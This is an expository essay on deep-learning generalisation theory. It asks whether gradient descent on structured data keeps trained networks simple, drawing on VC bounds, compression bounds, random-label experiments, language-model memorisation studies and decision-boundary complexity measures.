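# Does gradient descent on structured data keep neural networks simple?

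## Capacity, fit and the complexity of the learned function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them. Many networks have far more weights than training examples and can match any labels, including random ones. Classical statistical theory gives no reason to expect such networks to do well on new examples, but with real data they often do. A common explanation is that the function a trained network computes is much simpler than the others it could have computed. Researchers disagree about where this simplicity comes from. One hypothesis is that regularities in the data produce it through gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

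Gradient descent starts from some setting of the weights, usually small random numbers. A loss function $L(w)$ scores how badly the outputs match the training examples, averaged over all of them. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a short way against it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. The update rule has no explicit term for simplicity.

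### Three quantities in one small example

A quadratic $f(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$ can fit two training examples, with outputs of 1 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$, in many ways. It fits both exactly whenever $c = 1$ and $a + b = 1$, so there is one exact fit for every value of $a$. With $a = 0$, the fit is the straight line $x + 1$. With $a = 100$, it is $100x^2 - 99x + 1$, which falls to about −23.5 between the two points and reaches 203 at $x = 2$, where the line gives 3.

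The capacity of a class of models is how many different functions or labelings it can represent over all settings of its weights. The line and the steep parabola come from the same class, so they share a capacity. Fit is how closely one trained model matches its training data, and the line and the parabola fit equally well. They differ only in learned complexity, which is how complicated the trained function is. The constant function 1.5 is simpler than either but misses both points by 0.5, so low complexity is of little use without fit.

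The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between "expressive capacity" and "effective complexity", again using the example of a quadratic whose leading coefficient is zero. It defines the capacity of a class as the largest effective complexity of any function in it, so a trained network can be much less complex than its class allows.

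Neural networks have no agreed measure of complexity comparable to the degree of a polynomial. Researchers count the linear pieces of the function, measure the size of the weights, or look for the function's shortest description, and a result under one measure may not hold under another. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that dividing all the weights by the same number shrinks them without changing any classifications, so weight size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs.

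### VC dimension, and why its guarantee fails for large networks

The classical measure of capacity for classifiers is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line in the plane can classify points by labeling one side plus and the other minus. Such lines can produce all $2^3 = 8$ labelings of three points at the corners of a triangle. If all three labels agree, the line passes to one side of the triangle. Otherwise, one label differs from the other two, and the line cuts off that corner.

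Lines in the plane can produce every plus/minus labeling of three points that are not all on one line, but they cannot do this for any four points. If one point lies inside or on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them, because any half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle. Otherwise, the points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. No line can separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other, because the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, although lines still achieve 14 of the 16 labelings of four points in general position.

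VC dimension matters because it limits the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. For a classifier chosen independently of the $n$ training examples, the training error is an average of $n$ independent outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality the gap exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But a trained classifier depends on the examples, so a guarantee has to cover every classifier that training might return. For a class of $N$ functions, the probability that any of them has a gap above $t$ is at most the sum of the individual bounds, $Ne^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{(\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/2n}$.

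Infinite classes need a substitute for $\ln N$, and VC dimension provides it. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes it as the logarithm of a class's "intrinsic" size. Apart from constants and logarithms, the gap then scales as

$$\sqrt{\text{VC dimension} / n}$$

For lines in the plane and 50,000 examples, this bound is about 0.008, but for large networks it is useless. Consider a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension of such a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers lies between constant multiples of $WL\log(W/L)$ and $WL\log W$. With a million weights and ten layers, $WL$ is ten million, and $\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000/50{,}000}$ is about 14. An error rate cannot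 exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. Sharper constants would not help much, because the guarantee must cover every function in the class, including those that match the training labels and are wrong almost everywhere else.

Neyshabur's thesis also describes an experiment in which greater capacity did not worsen generalisation. Networks with one hidden layer learned to classify MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with no penalty on complexity. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the 50,000 training images perfectly, yet adding more units kept lowering the error on new images. To rule out the possibility that larger networks did better only because they could represent digits better, Neyshabur replaced the labels with the outputs of a network with four hidden units, which every larger network could represent exactly. Test error still fell as network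 size increased when the networks were trained on 2,000 of these relabelled images.

Neyshabur concluded that something other than size limits complexity, and that the optimiser is probably the source of this limit. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. A different optimiser, conjugate gradient on the full training set, gave almost identical results. A bias common to gradient methods could explain this, but a bias of the architecture could explain it just as well.

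### A guarantee for one function

A better bound has to stop treating all functions in the class alike. Choose a code before seeing the data: a rule that gives each function $h$ its own string of $K(h)$ bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. For any such code the quantities $2^{-K(h)}$ add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses this fact to divide the failure probability unequally, so that a function with a short string receives a large share. Give $h$ the share $\delta\, 2^{-K(h)}$, set Hoeffding's $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to it, and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class then satisfies

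$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the bound in this form in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. It depends on the description length of the function that training produced, not on the number of weights.

With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a function describable in 10,000 bits has a gap of at most about 0.26. At 1,000,000 bits the bound is about 2.6, which is vacuous. The bound equals 1 at roughly 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. A million weights stored at 32 bits each take 32 million bits and give a bound near 15, no better than the VC calculation. So the bound is informative for a large network only if the network's function compresses to a tiny fraction of the size of its stored weights.

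The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise anyone could assign the trained network a one-bit string and claim a gap close to zero.

In practice, a compressed file can stand in for the shortest description. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, suggests training with any optimiser, recording the training error, measuring the file size, and substituting both into the bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, did this with a refined version of the bound. They restricted training to a random low-dimensional slice of weight space, rounded the coordinates to a few levels, and compressed the result. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they guaranteed an error below 58.2% using a code that did not depend on the data. Random guessing gives an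 error of 90%, so the guarantee is informative, though loose.

The result also concerns networks that Lotfi and colleagues trained to be compressible. It shows that this class of networks includes simple functions that fit photographs reasonably well, and that gradient descent can find them when restricted to a small subspace of the parameters. Ordinary training, which can adjust the parameters in any direction, might still reach a more complicated function.

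The bound guarantees a small gap when a function has a short description, but failing to find one proves little, because no general method can certify that a function's shortest description is long.

### Implicit regularisation

When many functions fit the data exactly, they all have the same loss, so something else must determine which one training returns. A penalty added to the loss can do this. Wilson gives the example of a very high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When it is fitted to points on a straight line, it returns that line despite its huge capacity.

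Implicit regularisation is a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes this preference to the algorithm, the initialisation (the weights from which training starts), the parameterisation and the path training takes. The clearest example is in linear models, where gradient descent on squared error converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point, as *Deep learning* (2021) explains.

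When many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, the one gradient descent reaches can depend on where it starts. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits exactly. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can move the weights only along that direction. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, but starting from (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4).

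The result changes if each weight is written as a square, $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$, and gradient descent runs on the $u$'s with very small steps, starting both at 0.01. Each $u$ grows at a rate proportional to its own size times its input, so $u_2$ becomes much larger than $u_1$. Training ends with $(w_1, w_2)$ near (0.016, 2.49), so the function barely depends on the first input. The data and the update rule are the same as before, and (1, 2) is still a solution, so the difference comes only from how the function is written.

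None of these preferences guarantees good predictions. Suppose the true rule is "five times the first input". On the new input (1, 0), the right answer is 5, and the three solutions give 1, 4.2 and 0.016. The solution reached from the arbitrary start at (4, 0) comes closest, by luck. A preference for small or sparse weights helps only when the true rule also has small or sparse weights.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

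In testable form, the hypothesis is that gradient descent on structured data reaches functions of low complexity even when the network's capacity is enormous. A test needs a measure of complexity chosen beforehand, a network that demonstrably could have fitted the data in a complicated way, and a description of the structure that does not refer to the outcome of training. If "structured" just means "data on which networks learn simple functions", no experiment can count against the claim, and finding a better definition is hard. If these requirements are met, one clear case of gradient descent ending in a complex function, on structured data that a simple function would have fitted, would refute the hypothesis as a general law.

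Networks could also learn simple functions for reasons outside the hypothesis. The candidate causes are the data, the optimiser, the architecture and the initialisation. Separating their effects means changing one while holding the other three fixed.

The obvious way to test the data's effect is to destroy their regularities, for instance by assigning the labels at random, while keeping the network and training procedure the same. If learned complexity jumps, the data were keeping it low. Less drastic changes are harder to interpret. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10, their guarantee got worse. But convolutional networks scan an image with small local filters, so shuffling the pixels changes both the data and how well the architecture suits them.

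The optimiser's effect is harder to isolate, because almost everyone trains networks with gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD with a procedure that uses no gradients. It draws random weights, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise draws again. If the random draws give equally simple functions, gradient descent is not the source of the simplicity. Researchers disagree sharply about what to expect. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) holds that most solutions which fit the training data generalise badly, so the optimiser must be steering training towards the good ones. Wilson holds that in large networks the good solutions vastly outnumber the bad, so little steering would be needed.

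Untrained networks can provide evidence that the architecture favours simple functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) raises the possibility that networks with random weights are already biased towards simple functions and that this bias merely survives training. Goldblum and colleagues report that randomly initialised language models favour simple sequences, which neither data nor gradient descent can explain. This preference could come from the architecture or from the distribution of the initial weights, and separating the two requires varying that distribution while keeping the architecture fixed.

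Peleg and Hein also varied the starting weights. They trained 2,000 small image networks on the same 16 MNIST digits, all zeros and sevens, until each fitted them perfectly. Average test accuracy was 83.6% when the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and 96.3% when they were properly scaled. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant does not change any classification in a ReLU network, so the scale must have affected accuracy by changing how training proceeded. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes nearly flat once the network classifies every training digit correctly. SGD then stalls while the decision boundary (the set of inputs where the label switches) is still close to the training points. Test accuracy is only a stand-in for simplicity here, but the experiment shows that the effect of gradient descent depends on the starting weights.

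The hypothesis combines two of the four causes, structured data and gradient descent, so changing one at a time does not fully test it. A fuller test would fit both structured and unstructured data, each once by gradient descent and once by random draws. If structured data give simple functions under both procedures, the hypothesis remains true as worded, but gradient descent has no special role in keeping the functions simple.

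## The same model trained on real data and on noise

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) had already reported the widening experiments that Neyshabur's thesis describes. The pattern also held on CIFAR-10, and test error did not rise even when there were more weights than training examples.

They then tried to provoke overfitting by randomly changing 5% of the labels in training sets of 2,000 images. A wide network has more than enough capacity to fit the wrong labels, and doing so could have worsened its other predictions. Test error still fell as width increased, but 95% of the labels were intact, so the data kept most of their structure.

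### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a class chosen at random from the ten. They trained two small convolutional networks, modelled on Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. They used the same learning rate and other training settings for true and random labels. The results below are for networks without explicit regularisation, all of which fitted the true labels perfectly.

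| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

On random labels, test accuracy was 10%, the rate expected from guessing. A full-size Inception network also fit most of the random labels on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. It reached 95.20% training accuracy without retuning, and 0.11% test accuracy.

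The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. With random labels, the loss was slow to start falling but then fell quickly. Zhang and colleagues also randomised intermediate fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but fitting took longer as corruption increased, and test error climbed steadily towards 90%. At intermediate levels, the networks were therefore using the remaining signal while also fitting the noise.

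Other runs altered the images. One applied the same random permutation to the pixels of every training and test image, another gave each image its own permutation, and a third replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The networks could still fit the training set. Inception began to converge sooner on the noise images than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to assign. If so, structure in the inputs can make mismatched labels harder to fit.

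Without explicit regularisation, the networks had lower test accuracy but still generalised. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on CIFAR-10 with randomly cropped training images and weight decay (a penalty on the sum of squared weights), and 85.75% with neither. Accuracy fell further on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, though guessing would give 0.1%. Regularisation also did not reliably stop networks from fitting noise. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The small AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

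### What the experiment rules out

The result defeats explanations that depend only on the model class. VC dimension is one, and Rademacher complexity is another. For a class $H$ of classifiers with outputs of ±1, the Rademacher complexity on $n$ inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is a random label of +1 or −1. The formula takes the classifier that agrees best with the random labels and averages its agreement over all labelings. A class that can fit every labeling scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound on error is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues infer from the random-label runs that their networks score close to 1.

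They also reject uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a learning algorithm's output. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and has the same value for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap is small with true labels and large with random ones.

The experiment also rules out the possibility that the architecture can represent very complicated functions but SGD never reaches them. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the "effective capacity" of a training procedure as the set of functions it can reach on some dataset. This set includes functions that fit pure noise, since SGD reaches them when trained on random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the effective class were simple, the generalisation gap would be small whatever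 the labels. Test error on random labels is unavoidably high, so training error would have to be high too, but it is close to zero. Any tendency of gradient descent to confine these networks to simple functions must therefore also depend on the data.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can fit noise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and gives each input its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that input's position. The leftmost input activates only the first unit, the next activates the first two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights from left to right, and each new weight corrects one more output without changing the earlier ones. Each CIFAR-10 image had 2,352 numbers after cropping, so 102,352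 weights would be enough to fit all 50,000 images. The smallest network in the table has more than ten times as many.

These results measure error, not the complexity of the learned function, but for random labels a counting argument gives a lower bound on that complexity. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images, or about $2^{166{,}096}$. Fewer than $2^{166{,}000}$ descriptions are shorter than 166,000 bits, and each describes a function that produces only one labeling of the images, so functions with such short descriptions can match fewer than one in $2^{96}$ of the possible labelings. Any function that fits the random labels exactly therefore almost certainly needs a description of about 21 kilobytes or more, no matter how it was found.

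The function a model learns from true labels need not be simple. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. It stores the whole training set and fits random labels perfectly, yet still does better than chance on real photographs. Good test accuracy alone therefore does not show that a network has learned a simple function. Evidence of simplicity has to come from how the network learns or from the function itself.

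### Order, speed and sensitivity

Arpit and colleagues compared training on real data with training on noise. They reasoned that all examples would be about equally hard for a network that stored them one by one, but some would be much easier than others for a network that used shared patterns. They trained a fully connected network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With Gaussian noise as inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, so the network found some shared patterns even there.

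Larger training sets also took longer to fit, and the increase was much greater when noise had replaced some of the inputs. The model has to store each new noise image separately, whereas a new photograph of a familiar kind is partly redundant with those already in the training set.

The experiment measured how much a small change to one training example would alter the network's average loss later in training. It used a small network with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits. Only some of the real digits had a large influence, while nearly all of the random inputs did. A difference remained even when each example had its own class, so that the labels contained no shared pattern. This means that regularities in the inputs affected training on their own.

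When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. It then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. So gradient descent first learned patterns that carried over to new images and fitted the exceptions later.

This order depends on the kind of error. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) repeated the comparison on CIFAR images labelled by human annotators, whose mistakes cluster on ambiguous or misleading pictures. Networks memorised these mistakes more readily than randomly generated ones at the same error rate. Consistent human mistakes form a pattern, and training fits it just as it would fit a correct one.

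### Measuring the learned function

Arpit and colleagues also measured learned complexity directly. They call an image critical if changing each pixel by at most $r$ can change the predicted class. They set $r$ to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, far too small a change for a person to notice. The critical sample ratio is the fraction of images that are critical. A high ratio means that decision boundaries run close to much of the data, as they must when a function divides its input space into many small regions.

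On CIFAR-10, the ratio was higher for networks trained on random labels or random inputs than for networks trained on the real data. Corrupting more of the training set, from 20% to 80%, raised the ratio on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With partly random labels, the ratio rose sharply as the network moved from learning the real patterns to fitting the noise. The ratio is more direct evidence about simplicity than test accuracy is, because it doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct. However, it relies on a search for nearby images, which can miss some, and it describes the function only close to the data.

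A second measure seems at first to give the opposite answer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network $f$ on a dataset $D$ as

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_F^2$$

Geometric complexity is the average squared steepness of the network's raw output scores as the input varies. It is zero for a constant function and equals the sum of the squared coefficients for a linear function. In experiments with an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network trained on MNIST, geometric complexity fell as the share of mislabeled training images rose from 0% to 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%.

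The difference probably arises because Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity at the moment of highest test accuracy rather than at the end of training. In the experiments by Arpit and colleagues, that moment came before the networks had fitted most of the noise. The two results are compatible if label noise keeps the function simpler early in training and makes it more complex later, once the network fits the wrong labels. Geometric complexity also depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling all the raw scores quadruples it without changing any classification, so networks may appear simpler just because contradictory labels make them less confident. The critical sample ratio depends only on the predicted class, so it avoids this problem.

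### Random strings and real text in language models

The same comparison can be made with language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, first measured capacity on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. A model that gives a string probability $p$ can be used to encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. The number of bits this saves, compared with 704, is the amount the model has memorised, because random strings contain no patterns to learn.

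They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models did not use most of the added precision to store data.

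These are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may miss settings of the weights that would store more. The measured capacity per weight also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to random labels and again found that storage grows roughly in proportion to size, but at only about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of trainable weights attached to a pretrained model. It reports 2.00 bits per weight for one model with 1.5 billion weights, but notes that short training runs may have understated the capacity.

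Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with duplicate passages removed. A model can compress real text without memorising it, because it can predict much of the text from general patterns of English. They therefore counted only the bits a model saved in encoding its training text compared with a reference model trained on far more text, and called this quantity unintended memorisation.

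As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation increased until the data exceeded the model's capacity, as it had with random strings, but then it fell instead of levelling off. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached capacity and dropped rapidly beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. With the largest datasets, a model given the start of a passage continued it correctly about as often for unseen passages as for training passages. Its successes on training text were therefore due to general prediction and not to storage.

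These findings fit poorly with the simplest form of the hypothesis. As long as the models had spare capacity, gradient descent on structured text led them to memorise. One reason may be that the start of a sentence leaves many continuations open, whereas a photograph nearly determines its label. To bring its training loss close to the minimum, a model has to store which continuation occurred, and the counting argument applies to this unpredictable part of the text just as it does to random labels.

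When a model has more training data than it can store, the likely cause of simplicity also changes. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a model which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them. Limited capacity did not constrain the image networks in the random-label experiments, but large language models usually have more training data than they can store. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If the 3.6 bits per weight measured on small models holds at that size, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000 of its training text.

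### Description-length bounds for language models

The memorisation experiments measure how much a model stores about its training text, whereas description-length bounds count the bits needed to specify the whole model. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) derived the first informative guarantees of this kind for language models, covering models with over 800 million weights. Larger models could be compressed more and had better bounds.

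These guarantees treated each document as one independent example, which left so few examples that only heavily compressed models qualified. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that these compressed models produced ungrammatical text, so the bounds revealed little about models anyone would use. By counting tokens instead of documents, it extended informative bounds to models with 70 billion weights.

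*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* analyzes how generalization guarantees change as model and dataset grow together. A common rule for using training compute efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. If a model compresses to four bits per weight, its description then takes about 0.2 bits per training token, whatever the model's size. The generalization bound also depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and how much performance is lost by rounding the weights, and both terms shrink with scale. Larger models therefore have better guarantees even though their descriptions are longer. In this sense they are simple relative to their data, though not in absolute terms.

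*Requential Coding* (2026) tightened this bound with a shorter code for the model, built on training data that the model itself generates. With the dataset fixed at 2 billion tokens of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Any growth in description length therefore raised the bound by less than the better fit lowered it. Bounds that rely on rounding the weights of an ordinarily trained model got worse with size, so much of the result depends on the code, and a poor code can make complexity appear to increase.

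*Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, raises a related objection to the image-classification bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The complexity term in these bounds hardly changes as the training set grows, although it should change if it tracked the difficulty of the learning problem. The compressed network can also have a much higher training error than the original, which fits its data almost perfectly. The bound may therefore describe the compression scheme better than it explains why the original network generalises.

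Prequential coding avoids compressing the finished weights. Sender and receiver train identical copies of a model as the data arrive, and the sender encodes each new label using the model trained on the earlier ones. Early labels take more bits because the model has learned little. The regret is the number of extra bits used compared with encoding all the labels using the final model. Researchers have often treated it as an estimate of the model's description length, reasoning that the receiver ends up with both the labels and the trained model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim, in which the regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. But the theorem measures that length relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce on the given inputs. A short description then means that the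 weights are typical of that algorithm, so the bound cannot show how much the algorithm contributed to their simplicity.

### Whether gradient descent is the cause

The random-label experiments changed the labels but kept the same architecture, optimiser and method of drawing initial weights, so the difference in outcome must come from the data. This does not identify gradient descent as the mechanism. The counting argument shows that every method that fits random labels exactly, including a lookup table, returns a complex function. The rise in complexity on noise therefore results from the fit and would appear with any optimiser.

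The informative result is that the model learns a relatively simple function from real data. The contrast with noise does not settle whether finding that function depended on a bias in SGD or whether simple fits are common anyway. Neyshabur and colleagues favoured the first explanation, but they did not sample exact fits to the training data to check that most of them predict badly. Wilson takes the other side, arguing that any flexible model class with a mild preference for simple solutions, not just neural networks, can generalise well despite a perfect fit.

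Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear model in which each training image contributes according to its similarity to the new one. They found the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, without gradient descent, and got a test error of 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, a similar solution built on 32,000 random, untrained image filters had a test error of 17%. Of all the exact fits, this method selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent starting from zero would also reach. So running gradient descent was unnecessary, but the method still favored one exact fit over the others. Smaller weights did not reliably mean better accuracy, since preprocessing the MNIST images halved the test error while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

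Dherin and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the training procedure, training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2. Every network reached zero training loss, but higher learning rates gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Smaller batches had the same effect. The settings of SGD therefore influence which zero-loss solution it finds. But they compared only versions of SGD, so their results don't show whether a method without gradients would have found a more complicated solution.

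## Deep networks trained on linearly separable data

The image networks in the random-label experiments were too large for researchers to examine the whole function they had learned. Researchers can draw the function when a network has only two inputs, and if a straight line separates the two classes, they know the simplest classifier in advance. Hu and colleagues use linearly separable data to illustrate how the training set affects learned complexity. They say the same model, trained in the same way, ends up far simpler on such data than on ImageNet.

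In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) trained three fully connected ReLU networks to sort points in the plane into two classes, with no explicit regularisation. The networks had 3, 6 and 9 hidden layers and 107, 517 and 1,743 parameters (weights and biases). Apart from shifting and rescaling, each of the three datasets contained the one before, so any classifier that fitted the third would also fit the first two. This ordered the datasets by difficulty without requiring a general definition of complexity. A straight line separated the classes in the first dataset, while the other two required bent boundaries.

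On the separable dataset, networks of every size almost always learned linear or nearly linear classifiers. Snyder and Vishwanath then added noisy points to this dataset and retrained the largest network. Its boundary was no longer close to a line, yet every version of the network still classified all the original points correctly, with a loss near zero. The complicated boundaries therefore also fit the separable data exactly, but training reached them only when the noisy points were included.

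As in the random-label experiments, only the data changed, and any method that fits noisy points has to learn a nonlinear boundary. The result without noise is more informative, because a straight line and many nonlinear boundaries could all fit that data.

Snyder and Vishwanath express this in terms of capacity. The VC dimension of the nine-layer network may be as high as 710,000, but if training on separable data always returns a straight line, the VC dimension of the functions it can reach is 3. Their experiments, on one dataset, support only the weaker claim that training almost always returns a straight line, which is not enough for the argument.

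### Rewriting a network as a logical circuit

Each ReLU unit is on where its input is positive and off elsewhere, and the boundaries between on and off divide the plane into regions. The same units are on throughout a region, so the network computes a single linear function there and its decision boundary is straight. The decision boundary can bend only where it crosses a unit's on/off boundary.

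For example, suppose a network with two hidden units labels a point positive when

$$\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - 1 \ge 0$$

Each maximum is the larger of zero and its input. The total is therefore at least zero exactly when choosing one of the two for each maximum can make it so, which means $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ or $x_1 \ge 1$ or $x_2 \ge 1$. (Choosing zero for both would require $-1 \ge 0$, which is never true.) The network is an OR of three linear classifiers, and its decision boundary has three straight pieces.

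Adding a third unit, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 5)$, raises the number of regions from four to seven and changes the output wherever the new unit is on. But every such point already had a positive label, so the classifier stays the same even though the function is more complicated.

Units with negative output weights produce ANDs instead. The condition $1 - \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2) \ge 0$ holds only if $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. In a deeper network, ANDs and ORs alternate from layer to layer.

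Snyder and Vishwanath prove that this rewriting gives the same label as the network on every input. They also prove that the formula can keep only the combinations of on and off units that occur on the decision boundary, which they call boundary states. The shortened formula preserves only the sign of the network's output, which is enough to classify an input. On the second dataset, the nine-layer network reduced to an OR of six linear classifiers.

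### A measure based on the decision boundary

The measure of learned complexity that they attach to this formula is

$$2k \log_2(8esd)$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the formula, after merging units that always switch together on the decision boundary and deleting layers that add no bends. The variable $s$ is the number of linear inequalities, which Snyder and Vishwanath set to the square of the number of boundary states. The depth $d$ is the number of layers left after the reduction, and $e$ is about 2.718. Depth appears because weights in successive layers multiply, producing polynomials of degree $d$ in the weights. The expression comes from a 1995 theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum, which bounds the VC dimension of any class of logical formulas built from polynomial inequalities.

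The simplest case is a straight line. A direction and an offset specify it, so $k = 2$, and with one inequality and one layer, $s = d = 1$. The measure is then $4\log_2(8e)$, or about 18, which is about six times the true VC dimension of 3 even in this case. In general, $k$ matters most, because doubling it doubles the measure, whereas doubling $s$ adds only $2k$.

The table compares the measure with a bound on each network's capacity. The bound comes from the same theorem but does not depend on the data. The brackets show the number of boundary states, then the total number of regions.

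| Hidden layers | Parameters | Capacity bound | Separable data | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 | 8,400 | 18 (1 of 36) | 380 (10 of 121) | 1,870 (38 of 247) |
| 6 | 517 | 101,000 | 74 (2 of 80) | 252 (8 of 166) | 806 (19 of 507) |
| 9 | 1,743 | 710,000 | 74 (2 of 167) | 335 (6 of 622) | 22,000 (144 of 2,884) |

On separable data, the smallest network learned an exact line. Each of the two larger networks had two boundary states, so its boundary consisted of two straight pieces, and "essentially linear" therefore allows for one bend. The formula gives the value of 74 for $k = 5$, $s = 4$ and $d = 2$.

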